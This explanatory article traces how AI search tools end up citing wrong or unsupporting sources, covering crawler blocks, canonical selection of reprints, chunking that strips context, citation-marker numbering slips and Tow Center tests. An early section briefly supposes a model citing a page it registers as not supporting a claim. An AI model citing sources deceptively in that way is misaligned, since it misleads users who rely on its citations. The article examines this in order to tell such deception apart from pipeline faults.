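# How retrieval systems make AI search tools cite the wrong source

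## How an AI search tool gets from a question to a citation

AI search tools such as ChatGPT with web search, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity retrieve web pages, use them to answer a question in prose, and link to sources. They rely on a retrieval pipeline, the software that finds and fetches pages, splits and ranks their text, passes some of it to a language model, and turns the model's citations into links. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reviews research in which commercial tools frequently gave citations that did not match or support their answers. Many such errors can begin in the pipeline before the model starts writing.

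*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) connected a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia and gave the technique its name. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web through Bing, open pages and quote passages, which the software kept as references for the answer.

### What counts as a wrong citation

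Misattribution here means a citation that links to an address that returns an error, links to a page that does not support the claim, or names the wrong source, such as a reprint credited for another newspaper's reporting. Missing support is harder to notice than the other two because the link opens and the page is usually on the right subject. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) argues for checking citations sentence by sentence or claim by claim because a link can appear beside a statement without supporting it.

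Any of these errors could in principle be deceptive. In the narrow sense needed here, a model has intent when it presents a citation as sound while its own processing represents it as unsound. For instance, it might register that a page lacks a figure and still cite the page for it. An error "without model intent" involves no such mismatch. The model may have misread a page or never received the right one.

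A wrong link does not show what caused the error. If a tool credits a reprint, the search engine may have returned only the reprint, or the model may have identified the original and credited the reprint anyway. The reader sees the same link in both cases. A plausible technical fault does not rule out intent, either. Researchers need a record of what the model received, and then separate tests of what it did with that material.

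### Crawling and indexing

Suppose a fictional newspaper, the *Tarn Valley Courier*, publishes an article about two bus companies under the headline "Redline raises fares". The eighth paragraph turns to Redline's competitor, Hartwell, and the ninth begins, "The company cut a tenth of its rural routes last year." A national news portal reprints the article with permission (a syndicated copy), and an advertising site copies it without permission (a scraped copy). Weeks later, a user asks an AI search tool whether Redline has cut any rural routes, and who reported it. The citation to the *Courier* can go wrong at four points on the way to the answer.

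Long before the user asks a question, a crawler, which is a program that visits and downloads web pages, has to find the article. According to Google's guide to how Search works, its crawler follows links from known pages to new ones and takes lists of pages from site owners. Other software then analyses each page and stores the result in an index, a very large database. Many pages never reach the index. Google doesn't guarantee any page a place in it, and its crawler skips pages that need a login or that the owner has closed to it through robots.txt, a file in which site owners ask named crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages.

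AI companies also run their own crawlers. According to the *Bot reference* from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity each run one bot for AI search and another for an AI assistant. The assistant's bot is a user-triggered fetcher, which opens a page when a user's question calls for it. OpenAI lets a site allow its search crawler while blocking the one that gathers training data, and warns that search results can take about a day to reflect a change in robots.txt. A publisher who wants only to stay out of training data but blocks every AI bot by name may also drop out of the search results.

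If the Courier blocks crawlers and the news portal does not, the tool can still answer from the portal's copy, and it cites the portal. The block keeps the tool from reaching the original but leaves copies, summaries and rewrites available. Whether the answer cites the wrong source or lacks support depends on which of these the tool finds.

The Courier can lose its citation even if it blocks no crawlers. Search engines are designed to avoid showing the same text twice, so Google groups pages with similar content and selects one to represent the group. The address of that page is the canonical URL. Publishers can declare which address they prefer, but Google's *What is canonicalization* calls this "a hint, not a rule". Google's *Canonical*, a help page for site owners, adds that a duplicate can be in a different domain from its canonical page. Google can therefore select the portal's reprint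 over the Courier's original, and a tool that draws on the index may receive only the reprint. A reader who only wants to know about bus routes loses little, because the reprint contains the facts, but the user who asked who reported the story gets a wrong answer.

One company's index can serve many tools. Microsoft claims in *Elevating the Role of Grounding on the AI Web* that its grounding (the supply of current outside information to a model) powers nearly every major AI assistant, but it names no customers. If the claim is even roughly right, two assistants that give the same citation may have drawn on the same index, so their agreement is weak evidence that the citation is correct.

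### From the question to a list of results

Before the tool searches, a model usually rewrites the user's question into several search queries, a step that Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the system might search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", among other queries.

The best evidence on this step comes from *What Drives AI Citations*. Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about US home internet to ChatGPT and Gemini through the companies' interfaces for programmers. ChatGPT's interface returns its search queries and the list of pages it retrieved, neither of which the collected answers had shown. ChatGPT wrote about four queries per question and kept 43% of the question's words. It added a brand the user had not named to 28% of its queries. Between two runs of the same question on the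 same day, ChatGPT's queries overlapped by 2.7% and its cited pages by 15%. A tool may therefore credit the Courier in the morning and the portal in the afternoon even if neither the model nor either website has changed, so one wrong citation doesn't show how often the tool makes that mistake.

Each query returns a list of results, typically with each page's title, its address and a short extract called a snippet. The order of the list matters a good deal, and it differs from the order a person sees on a public search engine. Chen and Koudas looked for ChatGPT's retrieved pages in Google's top 50 results for the same queries, and 97% were missing. Google itself uses a different ranking for its models. The court's opinion on remedies in the US government's case against Google, which Search Engine Journal quotes, describes FastSearch, a system that supplies Gemini with results. It is faster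 than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are worse. Anyone who investigates a strange citation by typing the question into Google is therefore looking at a different list from the one the model had.

### Fetching pages and splitting them into chunks

Some tools write from the list of search results alone, while others open the pages. OpenAI's developer documentation lists three actions for its web search tool: searching, opening a page, and finding text within a page. Only reasoning models can do the last two. Developers can also switch off live access, which limits the model to stored results. A citation to the Courier may therefore rest on the whole current article or on something older and shorter, and the link looks the same either way. A tool may also search again based on what it has read, and Microsoft's *Evolving role of the index* warns that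 small errors in the early rounds compound in later ones.

Software rarely gives the model a long page whole. It cuts the page into chunks, passages that it can index and retrieve separately. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* gives the usual maximum as a few hundred tokens, where a token is a word or part of one.

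Most systems then use embeddings to pick the few chunks that bear on the question. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. It comes from a separate model, trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. To compare a query with a chunk, Lewis and colleagues multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products; a higher total means a closer match. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the query about bus routes is (0.9, 0.1), a chunk about buses at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and a chunk about football at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the system keeps the chunk about buses.

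Embeddings can miss exact strings. In Anthropic's example, a user searches for error code "TS-999" and gets passages about error codes in general. Many systems therefore add keyword matching. Some also pass the top candidates to another model, called a reranker, which scores each one against the query again. In Anthropic's tests, reranking narrowed 150 chunks to 20.

These calculations don't measure where a text came from. If the Courier's article and the portal's reprint have the same wording and the software cuts them at the same points, their chunks have identical embeddings and similarity scores. Some other signal, such as the website's popularity, then has to determine which ranks higher, and it may well favor the portal over a small newspaper.

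Splitting a document can also remove the context a sentence needs. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence from a financial filing, "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter", which as a separate chunk no longer shows which company or quarter it concerns. Similarly, the sentence "The company cut a tenth of its rural routes last year" in the Courier's ninth paragraph refers to Hartwell, but only the eighth paragraph makes that clear. If the software separates the two paragraphs and attaches the headline to the ninth, the only name in the chunk is Redline. The model's answer is then that Redline cut a tenth of its rural routes, with a citation to the Courier. The newspaper is the right one and the link works, but the article does not support the claim. Microsoft notes that this kind of distortion may not show up in any ranking signal.

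It is less clear how much this problem affects public tools. Google tells site owners that they don't need to break their pages into small pieces, because its systems can handle several topics on one page and show users the relevant part. A model that opens the full article can use paragraph eight, so it has a fair chance of getting Hartwell right.

### Writing the answer and adding the links

The software then combines instructions, the user's question, and the selected results or chunks into a prompt, the text that the model reads before it writes. Space in the prompt is limited, so selection continues at this stage. With the newer versions of Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the company's Claude models can write and run code that filters the search results before they enter the prompt.

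A source's position in the prompt can affect whether the model cites it. Chen and Koudas gave the model behind ChatGPT eight sources for each of 100 questions and rotated their order. The model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect. Both were small models reading constructed prompts, so the size of the gap may not carry over to the products people use. Still, a model could cite the portal instead of the Courier because of their order in the prompt, without judging either source.

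Most of what a tool retrieves does not appear in the answer. In the replayed questions, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages on average and cited three. The answer can also contain material from none of those pages, because a model can reproduce some information from its training without retrieving anything. This is called parametric memory. Lewis and colleagues saw it in the first system of this kind, which correctly answered 11.8% of the questions in one test set for which no retrieved document contained the answer. Chen and Koudas found that in 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question had not mentioned, no cited page contained the name. A link placed next to a fact from parametric memory can therefore lead to a page that never mentions it, even if the fact is true.

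The system adds the link last. In many systems, the model writes a citation marker, a short label for one of the sources in its prompt, and software replaces the label with the source's address. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude searches for "claude shannon birth date", receives a Wikipedia page, and writes that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The citation includes the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. In this case, the cited text includes the date but cuts off before any birthplace, so a reader has to open the page to check the birthplace.

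When a model writes a web address itself, the page may not exist. Its training data may have included hundreds of Courier links, each made up of the newspaper's domain, the year and a few words of the headline joined by hyphens. The model can then compose an address for the bus article that fits this pattern but leads to no page. Some broken citations are produced this way. But models don't always invent addresses. In the replay by Chen and Koudas, all 22,315 addresses that ChatGPT cited came from its search results. That result covers one small model, used through the programmers' interface with search switched on, and other tools attach links in other ways.

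### What researchers can observe

Outsiders can see the question and the answer but little of the process between them. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* describes selecting sources, writing the answer and displaying citations as decisions that platforms often make inside a black box. Researchers have found several ways to observe parts of this process, but none shows all of it.

| Kind of evidence | Stage it can observe | What stays hidden |
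|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The designed route from search result to marker to link | How often the design fails in use |
| Tests with known answers | The final citation, set against a source the researchers chose beforehand | Whether the index, the ranking or the model caused an error |
| Planted pages and server logs | Crawling and fetching: which program asked for which page, and when | What happened to the text afterwards |
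| Link checks | The final address: whether it opens, and whether an archive has a record of it | Whether a page that opens supports the claim |
| Laboratory experiments | Splitting and ranking, in a pipeline that the researchers control | Whether public tools split and rank in the same way |
| Claim-by-claim audits | The fit between a sentence and the page it cites | Which text the model actually had |
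| Tests for model intent | The model's handling of a source between reading and citing | Faults earlier in the pipeline |

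## What technical documentation shows about how links are attached

AI companies publish documentation for programmers who build products on their models. It explains what a citation contains and which part of the system supplies each piece, so readers can use it to identify which errors a design allows. But it describes how a system should work without reporting how often it fails, and a company's own chatbot may work differently from the interface it sells to programmers.

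A link can get into an answer in three ways. The model can write the web address as part of the text. It can write a citation marker, which software then turns into a link. Or it can write the answer without citations, and software can then look for pages that match each sentence. A product may use more than one of these methods.

### Addresses that the model writes

In the simplest method, which needs no extra software, the model writes the address token by token and the tool displays it. If the prompt contains the address, the model can copy it. Otherwise the model has to compose one from what it learned in training. The tool doesn't check the result against a list of retrieved pages, so every type of error is possible. The address may not exist, or it may open the wrong page or one that lacks the claim. Copying is more reliable than composing an address from memory, but one wrong digit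 in a long address can still break the link or, on a site that numbers its articles, open a different story.

The search tools that OpenAI and Anthropic sell to programmers supply citations separately from the text, but a model can also write addresses itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, a programmer asks the model to search NASA's website for why Mars looks red and to "include a source link". The model could put an address in its text, rely on the search tool's citation, or do both. Anthropic turns on web search by default in Managed Agents, its service for running AI agents, but without the citation feature. The model therefore probably wrote any link in such an agent's report itself, although it can copy real addresses from its search results.

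### Citation markers

OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers who build their own retrieval systems, describes the marker method in detail. The developer first decides whether the model can cite whole documents, passages or ranges of lines. OpenAI recommends passages for most systems, because line ranges are harder for the model and whole documents are less useful to readers. Software then gives each passage an ID and puts both into the prompt, often with a title and an address. The model writes markers that contain these IDs. A program called a parser finds the markers in the finished answer, and other software looks up each ID and inserts the link.

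If the software accepts only IDs on its list and takes each address from its own records, the model can't produce a nonexistent address. A link may still be dead because the publisher has removed the page since the crawler visited. The model can also cite the wrong source with a valid ID and a working link. For example, it might cite the news portal for a fact from the *Courier*, or attach a marker to a claim from its training data.

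Markers can also be malformed. OpenAI warns that unfamiliar marker formats cause citation errors, especially when the model has little room to reason or needs most of it for a hard question. The sample parser in OpenAI's guide skips any marker whose ID contains a forbidden character, which leaves the sentence without a link. The clean-up step removes only the markers that the parser accepted, so parts of the skipped marker can stay in the text.

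The parser also checks only the form of an ID. If a search returned eight results and the model cites a ninth, the ID passes this check, and the developer's lookup step has to catch the mistake. OpenAI's suggested prompt includes an instruction never to invent IDs, but a model can fail to follow it. The open-source library citeformer is stricter. If there are five sources, the only citation numbers the model can output are 1 to 5. This prevents invented citation numbers, but the model can still cite source 3 for a fact that is in source 2.

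Repeated searches make such mix-ups easier. In OpenAI's format, an ID combines the number of the search with the number of the result, so the IDs for the third results of two consecutive searches differ by a single digit. If the model gets that digit wrong, it cites a real page it found while looking for something else.

### How a numbering slip shifts every link

The model can also choose the right source every time and still end up with wrong links. Suppose a user asks what is changing on the buses in Tarn Valley. The retrieval pipeline finds four pages and numbers them in the prompt:

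1. the *Courier*'s article
2. Redline's list of fares
3. a county council notice about a meeting
4. a walking club's guide to local bus stops

The model writes three sentences and marks each with the correct number. But the software counts the pages in its list from zero, as most programming languages do, so position 1 is the second page.

| Sentence in the answer | Marker | Page the model cited | Page the link opens |
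|---|---|---|---|
| Hartwell cut a tenth of its rural routes last year. | 1 | *Courier* article | Redline's fares |
| A Redline day ticket now costs £6. | 2 | Redline's fares | Council notice |
| The council will discuss bus funding on 12 May. | 3 | Council notice | Walking club's guide |

All three citations are wrong, but a check for dead links would find nothing because every link opens a page about local buses. The *Courier* has lost its credit, and the walking club is cited for a meeting it never mentioned. If the answer had also cited the fourth page, the software would have looked for a position that doesn't exist, and the resulting error might have revealed the mistake. Without that error, a reader who clicks all three links would reasonably blame the model. Only the raw output, which still contains the markers, shows that the model cited correctly.

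The example is invented, and the documentation doesn't show that any public tool has made this mistake, but it does show how easy the mistake would be. Anthropic's *Citations* numbers documents, characters and blocks of text from zero, but PDF pages from one. The end number of a range refers to the first item after the cited part, so a citation to page 5 alone has the numbers 5 and 6. A developer who prints both numbers sends readers to page 6, which the model didn't cite. Links can also point to the wrong page if software removes a page from the list after numbering it. OpenAI's advice to keep the same ID for each source guards against this if the ID identifies the page itself rather than its place in the list.

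### The fields that developers receive in late 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each return citations as structured data alongside the answer. The fields differ, so what a reader or researcher can check depends on the company.

With OpenAI's *Web search*, each citation is an annotation that contains the page's address, its title, and a start and end position in the answer. In its reference pages, OpenAI defines the end position as the last character of the citation. The positions therefore locate the link but don't show how much of the text before it the page should support. One of the suggested prompts in *Citation Formatting* tells the model to put citations at the end of a paragraph unless the paragraph is long, so a link after four sentences may support all four or only the last. An investigator could check OpenAI's separate list of retrieved pages to see whether it included the *Courier*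 when the answer credited the portal. Some entries in the list are live feeds of sports, weather or financial data, which have no article for a reader to open.

Google's current guide for its Gemini models describes an annotation with the same name as OpenAI's, `url_citation`, and the same four pieces of information. But Google's start and end positions mark the part of the answer that the source supports. In Google's example, one link covers a sentence about Spain winning Euro 2024 and another covers the next sentence. Software written for one company's annotations could therefore misread the other's.

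Google also has an older format, described in Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata*, that returns a list of sources and a separate list of segments of the answer. Each segment includes the position numbers of its sources. The developer's software has to join the two lists, so it can make the same numbering mistake as in the bus example. The format also gives the segments' positions in bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of characters. In a sample answer about Chicago's weather in Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search*, one sentence contains eight degree signs. Each sign takes two bytes, so the sentence is 121 characters long but 129 bytes. Software that read these positions as character counts would extend the citation eight characters into the next sentence.

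Until Gemini 2.0, this format included a confidence score from 0 to 1 for whether a source supported a segment. In the Chicago sample, a sentence about a slight chance of rain has two sources, with scores of 0.63 and 0.65. A developer could have used these scores to hide weak citations, but from Gemini 2.5 onward the list of scores is empty.

The addresses in the older format can be redirect links, which lead to a Google server that forwards the reader to the publisher. In Google's example, each address is on a Google Cloud domain and the title is only the publisher's domain, such as "aljazeera.com", so a developer can't tell which article a link leads to without following it. The links also expire, remaining accessible for up to 30 days according to an older copy of a Google Cloud guide, *Generate grounded answers with RAG*. Anyone who checked such a link after two months could get an error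 even if the article were still online. Web archives are unlikely to have saved a temporary address, so they might conclude that the model had made it up. Studies that count dead links need to follow redirects before they expire and record where they lead. The example in Google's current guide has the publishers' own addresses, which would avoid the problem if live responses have them too.

Anthropic's citations also include the quoted text. When a developer supplies documents, software splits them into sentences, the model writes citations in an internal format, and software converts these into a quotation, a document number and a position. The model cannot misquote because software fills in the quotation. Anthropic states that the feature will not cite documents or locations that the developer did not supply. In the company's tests, the feature also did better than asking for citations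 in the prompt.

The quotation makes some errors much easier to notice. After the numbering slip above, the sentence about Hartwell's routes would appear beside a quotation about ticket prices. The quotation helps less when the text has lost its context. If the model attributes Hartwell's cuts to Redline, the citation can quote the *Courier* word for word: "The company cut a tenth of its rural routes last year." The quotation seems to support the claim, so a reader may decide not to open the article.

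Developers can also pass their own search results to Claude. Anthropic explains that each citation then carries the source and title the developer provided. If the developer's database lists the portal as the source of the *Courier*'s article, the citation repeats the error.

### Matching pages to finished sentences

Software can also add links after the model has finished writing. The clearest description is in Google's patent *Generative summaries for search results*, which Search Engine Roundtable says was filed in March 2023 and granted that September. Trade publications linked the patent to the AI answers Google was then testing in search, though Search Engine Land wrote only that it "may" describe how they worked. The patent covers both matching and markers with labels such as S1 and S2, but patents often cover several options, and a company need not use any of them.

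The software checks one portion of the answer at a time, usually a sentence. It picks a candidate page, which can be one that the model received or a top result from a new search for that sentence. It then computes embeddings of the sentence and of a passage from the page, and measures the distance between them. If the distance is below a set threshold, the software treats the page as verifying the sentence and adds the link. If not, it can try other pages, and a sentence with no match gets no link.

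The software can't invent a web address, because the candidate pages come from the model's sources or a search engine. But it can easily choose a page that doesn't support the sentence, since embeddings measure how similar texts are in meaning, not whether they are true. "Redline cut a tenth of its rural routes" and "Hartwell cut a tenth of its rural routes" differ by one word and would probably have similar embeddings. A threshold loose enough to accept paraphrases may well accept this pair too.

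Matching also changes what a citation means. Under the patent, the model can write an answer without any search results, and the software then searches for pages that agree with it. The reader sees a normal link to a page the model never read. The link can help the reader check a fact, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. If several sites carry the same article, the software may link to the first one it tries.

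Google sells developers a service of this kind, described in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*. The software compares an answer with a set of reference texts and adds citations sentence by sentence. The references must support the whole sentence, which is a stricter standard than similarity. In one example, a sentence naming Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as stars of *Titanic* gets no citation, because Winslet was in the film but Pitt was not. Developers can raise the citation threshold from its default of 0.6 to get fewer but stronger citations.

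Another example on the same page contains a wrong citation. The answer says that *Titanic* "was released in 1997". One reference text gives the full release date, but the citation points to the other, which describes the ship and its sinking in 1912 and never mentions 1997. It isn't clear whether the service produced this error or a person made it while writing the page. The answer as a whole has a support score of 0.99, which is reasonable because the references do support the claim, but the score doesn't show that one of the links is wrong.

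### What an index for AI answers needs to do

Whichever method attaches the links, most of the pages come from an index, and many indexes were built to rank pages for people. Microsoft argues in its May 2026 post that an index for AI answers must also supply individual facts with a clear record of where each came from. A person searching the web can skim the results, ignore a bad one and try another. An AI search tool combines the results into one answer, so the user has to open the cited sources to find a mistake.

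Microsoft considers attribution helpful in ordinary search, where users decide for themselves which sites to trust. For AI answers, it treats attribution as a core measure of quality and wants the index to record which sources are stronger evidence. Without that record, the software that attaches links can only cite the page it received.

Old information also does more damage in AI search. According to Microsoft, a stale page makes a list of search results less useful, whereas a stale fact can make an AI answer wrong. Stale information can also leave an answer with a citation that no longer supports it. If the *Courier* corrects its article after a crawler has stored it, the tool may repeat the old figure and link to a page that now gives the new one. To the reader, it looks like the model misread the article, although it reported the stored copy accurately. The Chicago weather sample has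 a similar problem, because one of its sources is a Google Search page for the city's weather, which will show a different forecast within days.

Microsoft also wants systems to decline to answer when the evidence is missing, stale or contradictory. It argues that the index should record conflicts between sources, because a system that silently picks one source may confidently state the wrong fact. Google's patent allows for hiding an AI answer and showing only search results when confidence is too low. Google Cloud's interface can return an answer without source links, for example when the sources it found were not relevant enough. Users may not notice that the links are missing, or may assume that an answer from a search tool came from the web.

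Microsoft's post sets out goals but doesn't show how far Bing meets them. It describes the main obstacle as a "measurement gap", meaning that search companies have decades of practice measuring whether results are relevant but are still learning to measure whether the evidence behind an answer is accurate, current and correctly attributed.

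## Tests with known answers and the citing of copies

Outsiders can measure how often AI search tools cite the wrong source by taking a passage from a published article, asking a tool where it came from, and comparing the tool's citation with the article. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published two such tests, in November 2024 and March 2025. AI companies have since replaced the products it tested, so its error rates don't describe the tools of late 2026. The tests are still useful because they recorded where the wrong links led, which in several cases was a copy of the right article.

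### Two hundred quotations

The Tow Center described the first test in Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024). Its researchers randomly selected 20 publishers. Some had licensing deals with OpenAI, some were suing it, and others had no connection with the company. The researchers took one quotation from each of ten articles per publisher, using only quotations whose source appeared in the first three results on Google or Bing. They then asked ChatGPT's search tool to identify each source, and checked the publisher, date and web address it gave.

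ChatGPT gave partly or wholly wrong answers for 153 of the 200 quotations, and it expressed doubt in only seven responses. More than a third of its responses cited the wrong source. In one, it attributed a quotation from a letter to the editor in the *Orlando Sentinel* to an article that *Time* had published ten days earlier.

Blocked crawlers explain only some of these errors. Forty of the quotations came from publishers that had blocked OpenAI's search crawler. Even if ChatGPT got all 40 wrong, it still got at least 113 of the other 160 wrong, or about 71%.

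The answers were also inconsistent. The researchers asked ChatGPT twice about a quotation from the *Washington Post*. It first named the *New York Times*, with the wrong date and no link, and then gave the right newspaper, date and link. The Tow Center thought the likely cause was the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. The two attempts may also have started from different search queries.

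OpenAI replied that the Tow Center had withheld its data and methodology, and that the study was "an atypical test of our product". The Tow Center said it had described its methods and observations to OpenAI but had not shared the data before publication. OpenAI was right that the test was atypical, since few people paste a quotation into a chatbot to find out who published it. The task may also be unusually hard for AI search tools. A search engine can match an exact string of words, but an AI search tool may lose part of the string when it rewrites the question. A tool could therefore do badly on this test and still cite the right newspaper when a user asks about the news.

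The choice of quotations also favored ordinary search. The researchers left out any quotation that Google and Bing failed to trace to its source, so the results don't measure how much better those search engines are in general. They do show that when ChatGPT couldn't find a source, it usually named one anyway.

### Eight tools and 1,600 queries

The second test, in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, used the same basic design with eight tools: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and two versions of xAI's Grok. The researchers again took ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They gave every tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and URL, for a total of 1,600 queries. They checked by hand whether each response had the right article, publisher and URL, and gave it one of six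 labels.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correct | All three were right |
| Correct but incomplete | Some were right and the rest were missing |
| Partially incorrect | Some were right and others were wrong |
| Completely incorrect | All three were wrong or missing |
| Not provided | The tool gave no information |
| Crawler blocked | The publisher's robots.txt shut out the tool's crawler |

Together the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signaled doubt in 15 responses and never declined to answer.

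These rates depend partly on how often a tool declines to answer. A tool that declined every query would have an error rate of zero but would be useless. Copilot declined more queries than it answered. Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, the paid products, gave more correct answers than the free versions but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

The overall error rate also combines different faults. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Grok 3 often gave bad URLs instead. Its answers included 154 citations that led to error pages, some for articles it had identified correctly. Its 94% error rate means about 188 wrong answers, so if each dead link came from a different answer, about four in five of the wrong answers had one. Models that compose URLs from memory can produce such links, and a publisher who wants credit would consider them a smaller failure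 than crediting a rival.

The researchers acknowledged several limits. They ran each query once and expected that a second run would produce different outputs. This matters less for a tool's total, which covers 200 answers, than for its result on a single publisher, which covers ten. They could read each publisher's robots.txt file but couldn't see whether the publisher also used a blocking service such as Cloudflare's, so a tool may have lacked access to an article that looked open. They also warned against extending the results to all models or news organizations. Only OpenAI and Microsoft responded to the findings, and neither addressed the details.

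### Copies in place of originals

In the cases below, the tool found the right text on the wrong site.

| Original publisher | Its relation to the AI company | Tool | What the tool cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | Blocked OpenAI's crawlers | ChatGPT | A scraped copy on DMS Retail |
| *MIT Technology Review* | Allowed OpenAI's search crawler | ChatGPT | A syndicated copy on Government Technology |
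| *USA Today* | Blocked ChatGPT's crawler | ChatGPT | A syndicated copy on Yahoo News |
| *Texas Tribune* | Partner of Perplexity | Perplexity Pro | Syndicated copies, for three of ten excerpts |
| *Texas Tribune* | Partner of Perplexity | Perplexity | An unofficial copy, for one of ten excerpts |

The *New York Times* article was an interactive feature about an endangered species of whale. DMS Retail had republished all of its text without naming the newspaper, so a reader who followed ChatGPT's link had no way to learn who wrote it. Futurism reported a similar case, in which ChatGPT used DNyuz, a site that had copied a *New York Times* investigation word for word, to answer a question about car companies selling drivers' data.

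A crawler block can explain why ChatGPT didn't cite the *New York Times* or *USA Today*, but not the other cases, because *MIT Technology Review* let the crawler in and the *Texas Tribune* had a partnership with Perplexity.

The Tow Center gave examples of copies but no total for all eight tools. The closest thing to a count is in *The Role of News Publications in AI Citations* from BuzzStream, a company that sells software to public relations teams. The report covers 4 million citations collected from ChatGPT, Gemini and two Google search products in the week beginning January 27, 2026. Of the citations to news sites, 6.2% went to syndicated articles. Yahoo was the most cited news site, although not every Yahoo page is a reprint.

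That figure is probably a poor guide to questions like the one about the *Courier*. BuzzStream's 3,600 prompts were mostly about large brands, such as whether Sony is better than Bose, and had no local angle. BuzzStream also measured the share of cited pages that were reprints, not how often a tool passes over an available original. If most stories are never reprinted, that share could be low even if tools often cite the reprint when one exists.

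### How software recognizes a near-duplicate

A search engine has to recognize copies of a page before it can choose one to represent them. In Search Engine Journal's *How Google Chooses Canonical Page*, Gary Illyes of Google describes one method, in which software calculates a number called a checksum from the text of each page and looks for pages with the same number. An ordinary checksum finds only exact copies, because changing a single word changes the number.

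To find near-copies, software can compare short runs of words. In the textbook method, it lists every overlapping sequence of, say, three words on each page. It then divides the number of sequences the two pages share by the number of different sequences on both pages together. The result is the Jaccard similarity, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. For sets of sequences A and B:

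J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The *Courier*'s sentence "The company cut a tenth of its rural routes last year" has eleven words and nine three-word sequences, from "the company cut" to "routes last year". If the portal's editor changes "routes" to "services", the three sequences containing that word change and the other six stay the same. The two versions then share six sequences and each has three that the other lacks. That makes twelve different sequences in total, so the similarity is 6/12, or 0.5.

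One changed word matters far less in a whole article. If the *Courier*'s article has 800 words and no repeated sequences, it has 798 sequences, and the change again affects three of them. The table compares the article with four other versions. The third row is for whole web pages, assuming 700 words of menus and other headlines on the *Courier*'s page and 1,200 on the portal's.

| Version on the other site | Shared sequences | Different sequences in total | Similarity |
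|---|---|---|---|
| Reprint with one word changed | 795 | 801 | 0.99 |
| First 100 words only | 98 | 798 | 0.12 |
| Exact reprint, whole pages compared | 798 | 2,698 | 0.30 |
| Full rewrite in new words | Few or none | About 1,600 | Near 0 |

A search engine that treated pages scoring above 0.9 as duplicates would catch the reprint in the first row but miss the exact reprint in the third, because most of the text on those two pages is different. Software therefore has to separate the article from the rest of the page before comparing pages. Google calls the main part of a page the "primary content" or "centerpiece", and groups pages where this part seems the same or very similar.

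The last row matters for AI search. "Last year Hartwell axed one in ten of its country bus services" states the same fact as the *Courier*'s sentence but shares no three-word sequence with it. If a site rewrote the whole article that way, this method would treat the site as a separate source.

Search engines use their own versions of this method. Comparing every pair of pages on the web would take too long, so software usually keeps a small sample of each page's sequences and estimates similarity from those samples.

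### How one page comes to represent the rest

After grouping the pages, the search engine selects one as the canonical page. Google aims for the page that is "objectively the most complete and useful for search users". According to Search Engine Journal's summary of an account by Illyes, Google uses at least twenty signals to choose the page and adjusts their weights with machine learning. Google's own examples include whether a page uses a secure connection, whether other addresses redirect to it, and whether the site lists it in its sitemap. These examples all concern how a site has set up its pages, so a large portal with a good technical team can do well on all of them without doing any original reporting.

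The choice also affects how quickly changes reach the index, because Google crawls the canonical page more often than its duplicates. If the portal's reprint is canonical, the *Courier*'s corrections to its own article may take longer to reach the index.

Microsoft gave publishers similar advice for AI search in December 2025, in Bing's *Does Duplicate Content Hurt SEO and AI Search Visibility?* It warned that copies divide the signals that help a page rank. If 100 websites link to the bus story and 70 of them link to the portal's copy, the *Courier* gets credit for only 30 links. Microsoft added that language models group near-duplicate URLs and choose one page to represent the group, and that this page may be out of date or different from the one the publisher prefers.

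Microsoft doesn't say whether the model does this grouping or the search software does it beforehand. Its post is advice to website owners and includes no measurements of how often either happens.

Manual tests by Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, suggest that the grouping is far from complete. In *AI Search and Syndicated Content*, Gabe (2025) looked at nine publishers whose articles also appeared on Yahoo or MSN. For one article, ChatGPT cited the original while Perplexity cited Yahoo. For another, Claude cited both versions side by side, so both had reached it. In a third case, Google's AI Overview seemed to cite the original, but the link went to another site that had republished the article. These tests show that tools can differ in which version of an article they cite, but they can't establish how often tools cite copies, because Gabe published only four examples, hid the publishers'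 names and wrote the prompts himself.

### When the original is missing from the index

If the *Courier* blocks crawlers, its page can drop out of the index, leaving the portal's reprint as the best remaining version. If the portal also keeps its copy out of the index, only the scraped copy on the advertising site remains. The tool can then cite that site without having ranked it above the other two.

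The whale article fits this pattern, because the *New York Times* had blocked OpenAI's crawlers and DMS Retail carried the full text. The *MIT Technology Review* case is harder to explain. The Tow Center confirmed that a traditional search engine could find each article, but ChatGPT may have used a different index. The final citation doesn't show whether the original was missing, it ranked too low, or the model passed over it.

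### What publishers can do about copies

Publishers have three main ways to stop a syndicated copy from replacing the original, and the two largest Western search companies disagree about the first.

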